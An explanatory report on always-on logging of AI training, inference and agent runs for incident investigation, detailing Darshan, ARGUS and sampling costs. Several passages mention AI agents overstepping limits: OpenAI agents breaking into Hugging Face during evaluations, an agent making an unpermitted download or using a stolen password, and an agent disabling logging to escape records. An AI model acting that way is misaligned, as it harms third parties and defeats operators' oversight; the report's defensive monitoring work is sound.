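# Always-on, low-overhead logging of AI training and inference runs for incident investigation

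## What is an always-on run log, and why keep one?

An always-on run log is a record that a computer system makes automatically each time someone launches an AI program on it. Each launch is called a run (or job), and "always-on" means that the system records every run by default. This is practical only if the overhead, the share of running time, memory or hardware that the recording uses, is small. Supercomputer centres already record ordinary scientific jobs this way, with tools such as Darshan. The main reason to do the same for AI is to investigate incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside what its operators permitted.

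An incident investigator arrives late and can use only what somebody recorded before anyone knew it mattered. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence by how fast it disappears. The memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model disappears first, since new data may overwrite it within a single request. Next is the context window, which is the full text in front of the model, including its instructions and any documents the software fetched for it. This text is usually lost when the request ends unless the serving software stored it. Network traffic survives only if a capture was already running. The model's weights and training data last much longer, but the developer usually holds them, out of reach of whoever was harmed.

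One reason to keep a run log is that a second run may well come out differently from the first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what a faithful replay depends on: the model version, the random seed, the inference settings, the state of every tool and document store, and any later update by the provider. In *NovaFabric*, which describes his open-source recorder for AI agents, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) calls such a rerun a new experiment rather than a reproduction. A laboratory that kept a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the seed and all the inputs is in a better position to replay a run, but it still had to record them at the time.

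### What counts as a run

A training run adjusts a model's weights in a long series of updates called steps. Pre-training one large model usually occupies thousands or even tens of thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, according to *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the tracing system that Tencent uses on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. The work is split into parallel processes called ranks, usually one per GPU. The ranks wait for each other at every step, so one slow rank delays them all.

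An evaluation gives a model tasks and scores the results. It is usually far shorter than training but can be riskier, because developers sometimes remove safeguards to see what the model can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during evaluations for which OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards.

A serving process loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests, which engineers call inference. It may stay up for weeks, so one run, meaning one launch of the process, can contain requests from thousands of unrelated people.

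An agent run is one attempt at a task by a system that calls a model in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, and chooses its own next step. The model usually runs in a serving process elsewhere, so the record of what the agent did and the record of what the model computed can be on different machines and often belong to different companies.

### One small run, recorded five ways

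Suppose an agent has ten minutes to repair a failing test in a small program. It calls the model 14 times and runs 11 commands, one of which downloads a software package from an outside server. Nobody had told the agent it could do this. The invented figures below show what five kinds of record would hold.

| Record | Contents for this run |
|---|---|
| Log | Some forty lines of text that the programmers chose to print, each with a time: "task started", "connection failed, retrying", "tests passed" |
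| Trace | Individual events in order, with start and duration: model call 1 began at 14:02:08.113 and took 3.2 seconds; a connection to an outside server opened at 14:06:41.870 |
| Profile | Shares of processor time, from a sample every 50 milliseconds: 61% in the test suite, 22% in the package installer, 17% elsewhere |
| Summary record | Run identifier, model version, start and end times, exit status, 14 model calls, 11 commands, 1 outside address, and a histogram of how long the model calls took |
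| Transcript | The instruction, the model's reasoning before each action (its chain of thought), the text of every command and everything that came back |

This report uses "run log" in a broad sense. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines a log as any record that arises from the use of an AI system, including transcripts and error codes. Perfetto's *What is Tracing?*, an introduction from the makers of an open-source tracing tool, uses "logging" more narrowly to mean that parts of a program emit arbitrary strings. It distinguishes this from a trace, which has a fixed structure and enough detail to rebuild the whole timeline.

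Profiling is the way to find out where the time went with the least overhead, but a profile is nearly useless for finding out what happened, because it doesn't record the order of events and may miss actions shorter than the gap between two samples. A trace keeps the order but takes up much more space. According to Perfetto, computing a single measurement from a trace takes megabytes of data, compared with bytes for collecting the measurement directly, which makes round-the-clock tracing impractical in many production systems.

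An investigator uses the summary record to find a run and the transcript to understand it. The "1 outside address" in the summary is enough to pick this run out of a million others and takes almost no storage, but someone has to read the transcript to learn why the agent went there. The transcript may show that the model had noticed the restriction and worked around it, or that its instructions never included a restriction. The transcript also has gaps. If a command quietly starts a second program, the transcript contains the command and its printed output, but not what the second program then did on the network. For a related reason, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging more than the conversation with the model. Its "activity log" covers the inputs and outputs of every component of the agent, including the filters and the code that parses the model's answers.

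### Always on, after an alarm, or by sample

Large training runs generate too much data to record everything in full detail all the time. *EROICA* (2025), a paper on troubleshooting such runs, estimates that a complete profiler produces about 100 megabytes per second for each worker process, or roughly one terabyte per second for 10,000 GPUs. Engineers therefore have to record less about each event, record only at certain moments, or record only some of the runs.

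An always-on recorder takes the first approach. It covers every run and every moment, but only in coarse detail, and it misses whatever its designers left out of the format. If the summary record in the example had no field for outside addresses, it would not show the download, no matter how many runs it covered.

Recording that starts after an alarm gives rich detail about a short period. EROICA, for example, starts detailed profiling once it detects an anomaly. Zhou and colleagues object that this can miss the critical window of a sporadic event. That is a real but limited problem for slow hardware, because the slowness tends to recur. In one 4,096-GPU training job they describe, step times repeatedly spiked to more than twice the expected length, wasting about 7% of the job's computing time, so a tool that missed the first spike could have recorded later ones. But if an agent uses a stolen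 password only once, a recording triggered by an alarm captures only the aftermath, or nothing if no alarm goes off.

A ring buffer preserves the events just before an alarm. It is a fixed amount of memory in which the newest events overwrite the oldest, so the last few minutes are always available. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder for Debugging Stuck Jobs* describes a ring buffer built into PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. While it is enabled, PyTorch records the operations in which ranks exchange data, and it writes the buffer to a file when the job times out or an engineer asks for it. This works very well for stuck jobs, but an agent's misconduct may not cause a timeout, and if a victim complains weeks later, newer events will have overwritten the buffer many times.

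Live monitoring also depends on an alarm. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now monitors its frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings. A monitor looks for trouble as it happens, but developers decide separately whether to keep records of the runs in which it found none.

Ordinary web services usually keep only a sample of their records, which works well for them. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a guide from the project behind a common open standard for such records, a sample of 1% or less can often represent a high-volume system very accurately. This is true for averages and common faults, but a sample that small will probably miss a rare event. If a cluster keeps a random 1% of its runs and the event occurs in *k* runs, the chance of recording it at least once is 1 − 0.99^*k*. That chance is 1% for an event that occurs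 in one run, and it passes 95% only when the event occurs in at least 299 runs.

That calculation applies to head sampling, where the system chooses at the start of a request whether to keep its trace. With tail sampling, the system waits until the trace is complete and can then keep, for example, every trace that contains an error. This is much better, but somebody has to write the rule in advance. A rule that keeps only traces with errors would have discarded the trace in the example, because the agent finished its task with all tests passing. OpenTelemetry warns that sampling done badly can lose critical information. MLflow is a tool for tracking machine-learning work, and its *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises developers not to sample when they trace calls to language models and agents.

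Incident investigation probably requires combining these methods. Developers can keep a small summary record of every run and turn on heavy GPU traces only when something looks wrong. For transcripts, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests that developers store complete activity logs for a default initial period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. Developers can then decide what to keep when this retention period ends, by which time they know more about what mattered. If harm comes to light after the logs are deleted, the summary record may be all that is left.

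### Finding faults and investigating incidents

Most existing recorders are meant to help engineers find out why a run was slow or why it crashed. *GPUAlert* (2026), for example, monitors a training job from the outside, with no change to the training code. It sorts a crash into one of 15 types and emails the owner a hint about the remedy, adding about three milliseconds per job. It scored 0.997, where 1 is perfect classification, on the twelve types that its developers reproduced on real hardware. PyTorch's recorder has a similar purpose, and PyTorch's post *Flight Recorder* explains how engineers at Meta use it to find out why a training job timed out.

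*ARGUS* compares ten such systems, and its criteria show how much this purpose shapes the field. The paper rates each system on overhead, level of detail, always-on operation, real-time analysis, ability to locate slowdowns and usefulness for optimisation. Those criteria are sensible for a company that pays for 10,000 GPUs, but none of them covers who launched the run, what the program did outside the cluster or whether anyone was harmed.

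An incident investigator needs to know what the system did, on whose instruction, and whom it affected. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes a sample record that helps answer the second question. In the sample, an agent is investigating a database failure. The record begins with an "envelope", written once, which contains the support ticket that triggered the agent, the versions of the agent, the model and the prompt, the on-call team that delegated its authority to the agent, and the access policy through which it did so. Performance tools leave such fields out because their users have not needed them. An engineer looking for a slow GPU, for example, has no use for most of them. Overhead is not the reason, since the envelope is only a few hundred characters long.

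The two uses also differ in how far the reader can trust the record. An engineer debugging her own job has no reason to suspect the log, and can delete it once the job works. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that people usually treat logs and traces as operational telemetry rather than as evidence. Evidence has to withstand a challenge in court or before a regulator, so it needs a documented history of who held it.

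Still, investigators can't always tell a fault from an incident at the time. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in lists an outage of an internal software store in early July, before the intrusion, which the agents themselves caused. Someone who investigates such an outage purely as a fault will want to restore the service. The same records could also lead them to the agents, if the records name the runs that were using the store.

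### The flight recorder, and where the comparison fails

People who propose such logs nearly always compare them to an aircraft flight recorder. PyTorch borrowed the name for its debugging tool, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls NovaFabric a black-box recorder. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, spells out the analogy in its *RAI Black Box* design pattern ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). To help explain accidents and near misses, the recorder runs continuously and stores sensor data, the system's internal status, its decisions, the behaviour of both system and operator, and the effects, all with times and locations. The comparison is close for one of CSIRO's examples, a self-driving car, because there is one vehicle, one driver and a physical place for the box. CSIRO leaves open what data to record and where to store it, and names privacy as the drawback.

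The comparison is much looser for a run on a cluster. After a crash, investigators look for the recorders in one wreck, but an agent run, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes it, is often spread across a laptop, a cluster and several providers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, the retrieved documents and the tool-call records. The model's supplier has the weights and the fine-tuning data, which contain the cause. The regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over, and the model has changed by the time it investigates. The supplier reaches its finding with high confidence, the firm with medium confidence and the regulator with low confidence.

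Aviation also has standing accident investigators with legal powers to take the recorder and read it. AI has no settled equivalent, and a complete log is of limited use to an investigator if its owner can refuse access. The October 2026 Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, an independent research nonprofit, came in to examine incidents at both companies, and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and what reaches the public.

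No single log can record everything about a run, because no one party has access to all of it. The practical alternative is a set of partial logs that their owners can join afterwards. This requires a common run identifier that travels with each request from the agent to the model provider and on to every tool. If any system along the way drops the identifier, the investigator has to match records by timestamp.

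## How do supercomputers record every job at almost no cost?

Darshan keeps one such partial log, a record of how each job reads and writes files (its input/output, or I/O). Argonne National Laboratory in the United States originally developed it for IBM supercomputers, and according to Darshan's website, computing centres around the world now run it in production. They use it mainly to find programs that waste the shared file storage. It doesn't record what the GPUs compute, which requires separate tools.

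Darshan adds little overhead because it keeps a limited amount of data about each file, no matter how often the program uses that file, and normally waits until the job has finished before combining this data or writing it to storage.

### From a file call to a log

A program that needs data from a file calls a function such as "read", which passes the request to the operating system. Darshan puts a wrapper with the same name in front of the real function. The wrapper records the time before and after calling the real function, updates a few counters and returns its result. The program's author doesn't have to change any code.

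A site can install the wrappers in two ways. It can add Darshan to its standard tools for compiling programs, so that every newly compiled program contains the wrappers. For Python, or for programs that are already compiled, a setting called LD_PRELOAD makes the operating system load Darshan's functions ahead of the standard ones. The first method is easy to apply to all users but slow to take effect. NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre, began turning Darshan on for all users of its Hopper machine in November 2012. Carns, Yao and colleagues report in *Production I/O Characterization on the Cray XE6* that it covered only 30% of compute hours by the end of March 2013, partly because many users were still running programs they had compiled before the change.

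Each process of a job keeps its own records in memory. *A Multiplatform Study of I/O Behavior on Petascale Supercomputers* (Luu, Winslett and colleagues, 2015) reports that these hold about 30 items for the job and another 162 for each file that a process opens, including counts of operations, total bytes, time spent and histograms of how much data each call moved. According to its manual, Darshan by default allows 4 MiB (about 4 million bytes) for these records and 1 MiB for file names, and most of its modules track up to 1,024 files per process. When a module runs out of space, it stops adding new files. The memory limits are therefore the same whether a job runs for a minute or a month.

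Most programs on these machines use MPI, a library for exchanging data between parallel processes, and call its MPI_Finalize function when they finish. Darshan intercepts that call. If every process opened the same file, Darshan merges their records of that file into one. It then compresses the records and writes them to a single log, along with the job's details and a table of file names. Normally, at most four processes write the log, because having thousands of processes open it would take far longer than writing the data. Merging discards some detail about individual processes, but users who need that detail can turn merging off and accept a larger log.

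The resulting logs are usually far smaller than a megabyte each. All the logs that Argonne collected in 2024 from Polaris, a supercomputer with 520 nodes (separate computers) and four GPUs in each, took up 10.82 GiB. *EROICA* estimates that a complete GPU profile of a 10,000-GPU job produces one terabyte of data per second, which would fill the same space in about a hundredth of a second.

### A million reads, worked by hand

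Suppose a program runs as a single process for ten minutes and makes a million reads from one file of 8 billion bytes. Of these reads, 600,000 fetch 500 bytes each, 90,000 fetch 50,000 bytes each and 10,000 fetch 2 million bytes each. The other 300,000 range from 1,500 to 9,000 bytes and average 4,000. The million reads move 0.3 + 4.5 + 20 + 1.2 = 26 billion bytes in total.

When the program makes its first 500-byte read, the wrapper sets the read count to 1 and the total bytes read to 500. It also adds 1 to the histogram's bin for reads of 101 bytes to 1 KB, and adds the time the read took to a running total. It updates these same values after every later read, without keeping a separate entry for any of them. The table below uses invented values, but its bins and its list of the four most common sizes follow the real job summaries for particle-physics programs in *Darshan for HEP applications*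 (Wang, Snyder and colleagues, 2024).

| Part of the record | Value after a million reads |
|---|---|
| Number of reads | 1,000,000 |
| Bytes read | 26,000,000,000 |
| Reads of 101 bytes to 1 KB | 600,000 |
| Reads of 1 KB to 10 KB | 300,000 |
| Reads of 10 KB to 100 KB | 90,000 |
| Reads of 1 MB to 4 MB | 10,000 |
| Reads in the other six size bins | 0 |
| Four commonest sizes | 500 bytes (600,000 times), 50,000 bytes (90,000), 2,000,000 bytes (10,000), and one of the varying sizes |
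| Position of the last byte read, counting from 0 | 7,999,999,999 |
| Reads that began exactly where the previous one ended | 640,000 |
| Time spent reading | 150 seconds |

If each of the 162 items takes eight bytes, the record of this file is about 1.3 kilobytes before compression. A trace that stored the start time, end time, position and length of every read would need 32 bytes per read, or 32 megabytes for a million reads. With a billion reads, the trace would grow to 32 gigabytes, while the record would stay the same size.

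An engineer can see from this record that the program spent a quarter of its time reading. Most of its reads were tiny, but the 10,000 largest moved 77% of the data. It also fetched 26 billion bytes from a file in which it never went past the first 8 billion, so at least 18 billion bytes were repeats. Carns and colleagues applied the same subtraction to 261,890 real jobs on Hopper and found 671 that had each reread more than a tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes). The worst was a physics program that read 548.6 TiB from files holding at most 1.2 TiB of relevant data. Some programs have a legitimate reason to reread data because they use files as an extension of memory, but the counters helped rule this out by showing that this program never read and wrote the same file.

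The record doesn't show the order of the reads, which part of the file the program reread, or what the data contained. Newer versions of Darshan also keep a heatmap, a histogram of how much data each process moved in each slice of time. The heatmap could show a burst of reading in the seventh minute, but not the individual reads.

Totals can also combine things an investigator wants to separate. One climate program on Hopper ran for 229 seconds on 40,960 processes and created more than 200,000 files. It spent much of its file-access time on housekeeping operations, such as looking up files' details and closing them. Darshan adds the time for all such operations into one total, so Carns and colleagues couldn't tell how much time each kind took.

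The most useful parts of a Darshan log for an incident investigator are probably the user ID, command line, job ID, start and end times, and file paths. If a program opened a file of stolen passwords, the log could show that it opened the file and how many bytes it read, but not what it did with the passwords next. Darshan skips some directories by default, so a password file in one of them would be missing from the log. It also does not record network connections, so the agent's package download in the previous section would appear, at most, as some newly written files.

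### What the overhead tests found

Darshan's developers published their first overhead tests, with jobs of up to 65,536 processes, in *24/7 Characterization of Petascale I/O Workloads* (2009) and found the overhead negligible. Snyder, Carns and colleagues wrote in *Modular HPC I/O characterization with Darshan* (2016) that it was negligible even for short operations in which the program mostly waits for a response.

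The 2013 test on Hopper dealt with random variation more thoroughly. Carns and colleagues used IOR, a standard program for testing file systems, to write and read 1.5 TiB from 12,288 processes. They ran 80 jobs over five days. Half used a single shared file and half used a separate file for each process, and Darshan was on for 20 jobs in each half. The jobs with Darshan were slightly faster on average, which can only be chance. Other people were using the file system at the same time, and the shared-file jobs took from 268 to 490 seconds whether or not Darshan was on.

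Carns and colleagues found insufficient evidence of a slowdown. But for the shared file, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average run time extended about 42 seconds in either direction, or roughly 12% of a typical run, so the test could have missed an overhead of several per cent.

They also timed the shutdown stage separately, which avoids most of this noise. With 98,304 processes, Darshan took 0.17 seconds on average to merge and write its records when all of them had shared a single file. When each process had opened 1,024 files of its own, more than 100 million in total, it took 24.8 seconds. Even that is short for a job that runs for hours, since it happens only once per job.

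For the 2016 paper, Snyder and colleagues tested a redesigned Darshan made of separate modules, to which developers can add new kinds of record. On Edison, another NERSC machine, they had 6,000 processes write 512 MiB each. They ran the program 15 times each without Darshan, with the old version, and with two configurations of the new version. Darshan increased file-access time by less than 2% in every case. The whole job usually slows by a smaller percentage, because only part of its time goes to file access. If that part is a tenth, the job would take less than 0.2% longer. Shutdown took under 7 seconds in every configuration, with up to 12,000 processes.

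These results are convincing for large, steady transfers, but the Edison test involved only about 2,000 calls per process. The wrapper adds proportionally more time when a program makes many tiny reads from data already in memory, because those reads are so quick. According to Darshan's manual, reading the clock was unusually slow on Theta, an Argonne machine, and Darshan has a faster clock option for such machines. The total added time is still modest. If the wrapper took one microsecond per call, the million reads in the example would add one second to a ten-minute run.

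An early version of Darshan could also slow other users' work. It requested each file's details when a process first opened the file, and on Hopper a single request could require contacting every file server. When 12,288 processes opened the same file, these requests added up to 1.7 seconds and kept the servers busy. The developers removed the request, so Darshan stopped recording the size of files when a program opens them.

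### What the collected logs showed

A site that leaves Darshan on for several years can study its whole workload, not just the few programs that experts know well. Luu and colleagues analysed about a million jobs from three machines, using four years of logs from Intrepid and 18 months from Mira, both at Argonne, and nine months from Edison. The machines' file systems peaked at between 88 and 240 gigabytes per second, but roughly a third of the jobs averaged no more than about 256 megabytes per second, the speed of a single USB stick at the time. More than a third spent longer on housekeeping operations than on moving data.

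The logs also showed where help would do the most good. Less than 10% of programs accounted for 90% of the file usage on a machine. On Mira, the largest consumer was an earth-science program that ran about 18,000 times and used 36 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). It spent more than half its time on file access. By comparing its runs, Luu and colleagues traced much of this to a group of shared files that every process wrote in small pieces. They could have seen from a single run that the program was slow, but they needed many runs to see how the delay grew with the number of files.

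A collection of summaries can also expose a fault that no user caused. In the 2016 paper, Snyder and colleagues ran a cosmology test program with 6,144 processes and found that files on two of Edison's storage servers took unusually long to write. NERSC's engineers confirmed that each of these servers was doing the work of two after an earlier failure. The test took 13% longer as a result.

The most recent large study covers Polaris, a supercomputer whose logs Argonne publishes after disguising the names of users and files. *Expanding Community Access to Real-World HPC Application I/O Characterization Data Using Darshan* (2025), by Snyder, Carns and colleagues, examines 611,606 logs from May 2024 to February 2025. One user's jobs moved 97% of all the data that passed through one of the three main file interfaces, though they made up fewer than 0.1% of the jobs that used that interface. In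 one of that user's jobs, each of eight processes wrote about a gibibyte to a file and then read it back more than 60,000 times.

About a third of the logs recorded no file access through any of the three interfaces. Those logs are useless for tuning storage but would still help an investigator, because they show that a program ran, when it ran and who launched it.

The study also found that Darshan's logs covered only about 20% of the machine's node-hours (a node-hour is one node working for one hour) in an average month. Even that is an overestimate, because the calculation counts a whole job as covered if any program within it left a log. Coverage fell below 5% in July 2024, when a single project that produced almost no logs used more than 40% of the node-hours, and rose above 40% the following February.

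The study doesn't give the share of machine-learning jobs. The logs would be a poor basis for estimating it, because many Python machine-learning programs don't use MPI and so aren't logged on Polaris unless the user requests it.

### Which jobs leave no log

A job that stops before it reaches the shutdown stage normally leaves no Darshan log. This is a serious weakness for incident investigation, because runs that end badly are the most likely to be missing. At NERSC, according to Snyder and colleagues, more than 30% of the jobs that used Darshan produced no log because they had run out of time or other resources, or had failed with an error. These jobs accounted for 45% of the core-hours. A site can't tell from the logs alone how many are missing. NERSC staff could calculate these figures only because a separate system recorded which programs contained Darshan, and on Polaris the job scheduler's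 records served the same purpose.

The redesigned Darshan can keep its records in memory that the operating system links to a file, so that updates reach the file even if the program crashes. This leaves one uncompressed file per process, by default in a temporary directory on the node, and the site has to collect and merge these files after the job. To keep the overhead low, the developers recommend storing the files in a part of the node's memory that acts as a disk, but a crash of the whole node would then destroy them. Darshan has offered file-linked records since 2016, and version 3.5.0 turns them on by default. Polaris was not yet using them at the time of the 2025 study.

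AI software has exposed further gaps. Darshan originally started and stopped with MPI, and it still logs programs without MPI only if a setting is turned on. The developers keep it this way so that Darshan doesn't log every trivial command, such as listing a directory. Darshan is therefore not always on, by this report's definition, for programs that don't use MPI. A site could turn the setting on for everyone and exclude the trivial commands by name, but it would have to maintain the list.

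Python programs often start helper processes and then end them abruptly, which bypasses Darshan's shutdown. PyTorch's tool for loading training data did this in some configurations, so the processes that read the data could leave no record of what they read. Darshan 3.4.5 fixed this for helpers that end themselves, but Darshan still needs the file-backed memory described above to keep records from a helper that another process kills. Python also opens many of its own library files, which can use up the 1,024 file records before the program opens any files of interest. Users can tell Darshan to ignore the library files or give it more memory.

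Users can also turn Darshan off or send their logs to a private directory. This is reasonable for a performance tool but would be a poor way to log AI agents, because an agent that controls its own settings could launch a program with Darshan disabled.

Some logs exist but are unreadable. Darshan's website describes a bug that the developers knew about only from occasional user reports of corrupted logs. Darshan printed no error when it wrote these logs, and the developers could not reproduce the fault. All the reports involved OpenMPI, a common version of the MPI library, but most OpenMPI logs were fine. Then Wei-keng Liao of Northwestern University found by chance a combination of settings that corrupted the log every time, while adding automatic tests for an unrelated feature.

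The cause was faulty file locking in OpenMPI 5.0.5 and earlier. To save time, OpenMPI sometimes reads a whole stretch of a file, changes a few parts and writes the whole stretch back. Without working locks, two processes can do this to overlapping stretches at once, and one can overwrite the other's changes. Darshan's developers avoided the problem by having a single process write the log whenever Darshan detects OpenMPI.

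The people who collected the Polaris logs had a similar experience. Their first script silently skipped days with tens of thousands of logs, because a standard archiving command could not accept so many file names at once. They changed the script to stop at any unexpected error and to list unreadable logs for someone to examine. Any system that collects run logs unattended needs checks like these and should also try to read each log soon after writing it. Otherwise nobody may notice that a log is damaged until an investigator needs it.

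### Detailed traces and live streams

Darshan can also record individual operations through a module called DXT (Darshan eXtended Tracing), which is off by default. Darshan's manual shows a test on a NERSC machine in which tracing performed about as well as the ordinary summaries, but it also warns that tracing may use more time and memory. Both are plausible, since the overhead depends on how many operations a program performs. The default limit is 2 MiB for each of the two interfaces that DXT traces. At 32 bytes per read, that is enough for about 65,000 of the million reads in the example.

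A user can also set DXT to discard traces that look unremarkable, for example by keeping a file's trace only if at least 20% of the operations on that file were small. This works like tail sampling and has the same drawback.

DXT still leaves the data on the machine where the job runs. The LDMS connector, added in Darshan 3.4.5 and built with help from staff at Sandia National Laboratories, sends data off that machine during the job. LDMS (Lightweight Distributed Metric Service) collects measurements from large clusters. Each time Darshan intercepts a file operation of a selected type, the connector can pass the details to an LDMS service, which forwards or stores them.

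With streaming, events that have already left the node are safe even if someone kills the job or the node crashes. The stream preserves their order, and staff can watch a suspicious job and stop it before it finishes. Streaming would also cover a serving process, whose ordinary Darshan log would be complete only after the process stopped.

With the connector, the amount of data again grows with the number of operations. In the 2016 paper, Snyder and colleagues describe a genome-search program that made 1.1 billion file operations with just four processes on one node. Darshan reduced them to a few file records. If the connector sent 100 bytes about each operation, it would send 110 gigabytes. Darshan's overhead was low in the tests because it did no communication while the job was running. The connector sends data during the job, so those results don't apply to it, and the manual gives no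 overhead figures for it. To use the connector, a site has to build Darshan with LDMS support, run a service to receive the data and switch on each type of event.

A lower-overhead compromise would be to copy the summary off the node every few minutes. The site would then lose only the last few minutes of counts in a crash, and the amount of data would depend on how long the job ran and how many files it used, rather than on how many times it read them.

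## What does it cost to record a training run on thousands of GPUs?

In published tests, always-on recording added between about 0.3% and 2% overhead to GPU training. That is low, but 2% of a 10,000-GPU cluster is the work of 200 GPUs, and none of the tests used more than 2,048. ARGUS collects the most detail of the recorders tested. Zhou and colleagues described it in June 2026, after Tencent had used it for more than six months.

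### Why GPU training is harder to record than file access

Because ranks wait for each other, one faulty machine can slow down hundreds of healthy ones. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam et al., 2024) describes a 768-GPU job whose steps suddenly took almost three times as long. Engineers checked all 96 nodes and found that a power fault on one had cut the power to its GPUs from about 400 watts each to 150.

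A recorder can cause delays. Suppose it briefly pauses each rank at random, on average once every 10,000 steps. In a job with 32 ranks, about one step in 300 would contain a pause. With 10,000 ranks, about 63% of steps would contain one, because the chance that no rank pauses during a step is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

GPUs also carry out far more operations than a file recorder handles. Zhou and colleagues report that each GPU runs between 10,000 and 100,000 kernels a minute, or up to a billion a minute across 10,000 GPUs. The genome-search program in the previous section made about that many file operations in its entire run.

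Darshan's method of timing each call doesn't work for kernels. The main processor (CPU) places a kernel in a queue for the GPU and then carries on, so a wrapper around that call would measure only the queuing time. The recorder has to get the times from the GPU itself without making the CPU wait.

Zhou and colleagues found general-purpose profilers unusable when left on throughout training. PyTorch's built-in profiler lengthened training steps by 20% to 44% and eventually ran out of memory. With NVIDIA's Nsight Systems running, an 8-GPU job produced invalid numbers at the tenth step and a 32-GPU job froze while the GPUs were exchanging data, but neither failure occurred without the profiler.

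### The three signals that ARGUS records

ARGUS collects three kinds of data separately, and engineers can turn any of them off without affecting the others.

The first is a series of samples of the Python call stack, the list of functions that a program is in the middle of executing. A separate program, py-spy, reads this list from the training process's memory. If a GPU is idle, the samples may show that the training program is waiting for data or clearing unused memory.

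The second is the duration of each phase of a step. In the forward phase the model makes its predictions, in the backward phase the GPUs compute how to change the weights, and in the optimizer phase they apply the changes. The GPUs also exchange data during the step. ARGUS places a marker in the GPU's queue before and after each phase, and the GPU records the time when it reaches each marker. A GPU has several queues, called streams, and the markers have to go in the right one. If ARGUS put the markers for a data exchange in the default stream, the exchange would appear to take almost no time.

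The third is a record of every kernel, with its name, launch time, duration and stream. ARGUS gets this from CUPTI, an NVIDIA programming interface. It connects to CUPTI through an environment variable when the job starts, much as Darshan uses LD_PRELOAD, so the training code doesn't have to change. Only the phase markers require small additions to the training framework.

ARGUS does most of its work without holding up training. CUPTI fills a block of memory with kernel records, and ARGUS passes the full block to a separate thread and supplies an empty one. A separate program on each machine then converts and summarises the records. The amount of memory is fixed, so if processing falls behind, ARGUS discards records to let training continue. Zhou and colleagues saw no such losses in production, but an investigator would still want the log to note any, because a gap in the records could otherwise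 look like an idle GPU.

To save overhead, ARGUS identifies training processes by their rank and command line and skips helper processes such as compilers and launchers. This makes sense for performance work, but ARGUS would probably have no kernel records of an unauthorised program run alongside the training job. At most, the program might show up as an unexplained slowdown in training.

### How 10 MB becomes 2.7 KB

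Each rank produces about 10 MB of kernel records per step. Most are near-duplicates because training repeats the same kernels in the same order. ARGUS therefore replaces the records with a count and two typical durations for each group of similar kernels in a time window.

A logger that summarizes kernel timings can't group kernels by name alone, because kernels with the same name may move very different amounts of data. Suppose a data-exchange kernel runs 400 times in a window, with 300 runs taking about 1 millisecond and 100 taking about 8. If a failing network link then doubles the longer runs to 16 milliseconds, the median stays at 1 millisecond and doesn't show the fault.

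ARGUS separates the two groups in four stages, which it repeats for every combination of kernel name, stream and rank:

1. It takes the logarithm of each duration, so that a doubling counts equally for short and long kernels.
2. It places a small bell curve at each value and adds the curves together, which gives a smooth line with a peak wherever many durations are similar. This is called kernel density estimation ("kernel" here means the bell curve, not a GPU program). The width of each curve is 1.06 × σ × n^(−1/5), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and n is the number of durations.
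3. It cuts the data at the valleys between peaks. It ignores a valley if there are too few durations on either side, or if the groups would be too close together.
4. For each group it stores the count, the median and the 99th percentile.

In the example, 400 records shrink to six numbers, the count, median and 99th percentile for each of two groups. The first group might have 300 runs with a median of 1.0 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 1.2, and the second might have 100 runs with a median of 8.0 and a 99th percentile of 9.5. After the link fails, the second group's median is 16 milliseconds. The method doesn't require the number of groups in advance or data from earlier runs.

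ARGUS uses these numbers to compare ranks that do the same job. It approximates each rank's distribution of durations by assuming that the logarithms of the durations in each group are normally distributed, with mean ln(median) and standard deviation (ln(99th percentile) − ln(median)) / 2.326. It then measures the difference between two ranks by the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between their cumulative curves: W = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx. In the example, a quarter of the kernels take 8 milliseconds longer, so the distance between the faulty rank and a healthy one is about 2 milliseconds. ARGUS flags a rank if its average distance from the others is unusually large.

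The summary loses the order of the kernels and can hide short events. In one job of about 4,000 GPUs, some steps took tens of times longer than normal. ARGUS detected the spikes in the step times, but its comparisons of phases and kernels missed the cause because the spikes were too brief. To find it, Tencent's engineers had to open the full trace, which ARGUS also stores in a compressed format. A single backward operation had taken 6.3 seconds, compared with at most 0.16 seconds for most of the others, because the program had stopped to compile some GPU code.

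### How much storage, and how many GPUs

The 2.7 KB covers only the kernel summaries. The phase durations add another 16 KB per rank per step, and the call stacks go into the compressed traces. The table shows how much space each kind of record would take up on a cluster with 10,000 ranks and 10-second steps, or 8,640 steps a day.

| Record | Per rank per step | Whole cluster per day |
|---|---|---|
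| Raw kernel records | 10 MB | 864 TB |
| Compressed traces, all three signals | 443 KB | 38 TB |
| Summaries of kernels and phases | 18.7 KB | 1.6 TB |
| Kernel summaries alone | 2.7 KB | 233 GB |

A 90-day run would produce 21 TB of kernel summaries and about 3,400 TB of compressed traces. A laboratory could therefore keep the summaries for years and delete most of the traces after a few weeks.

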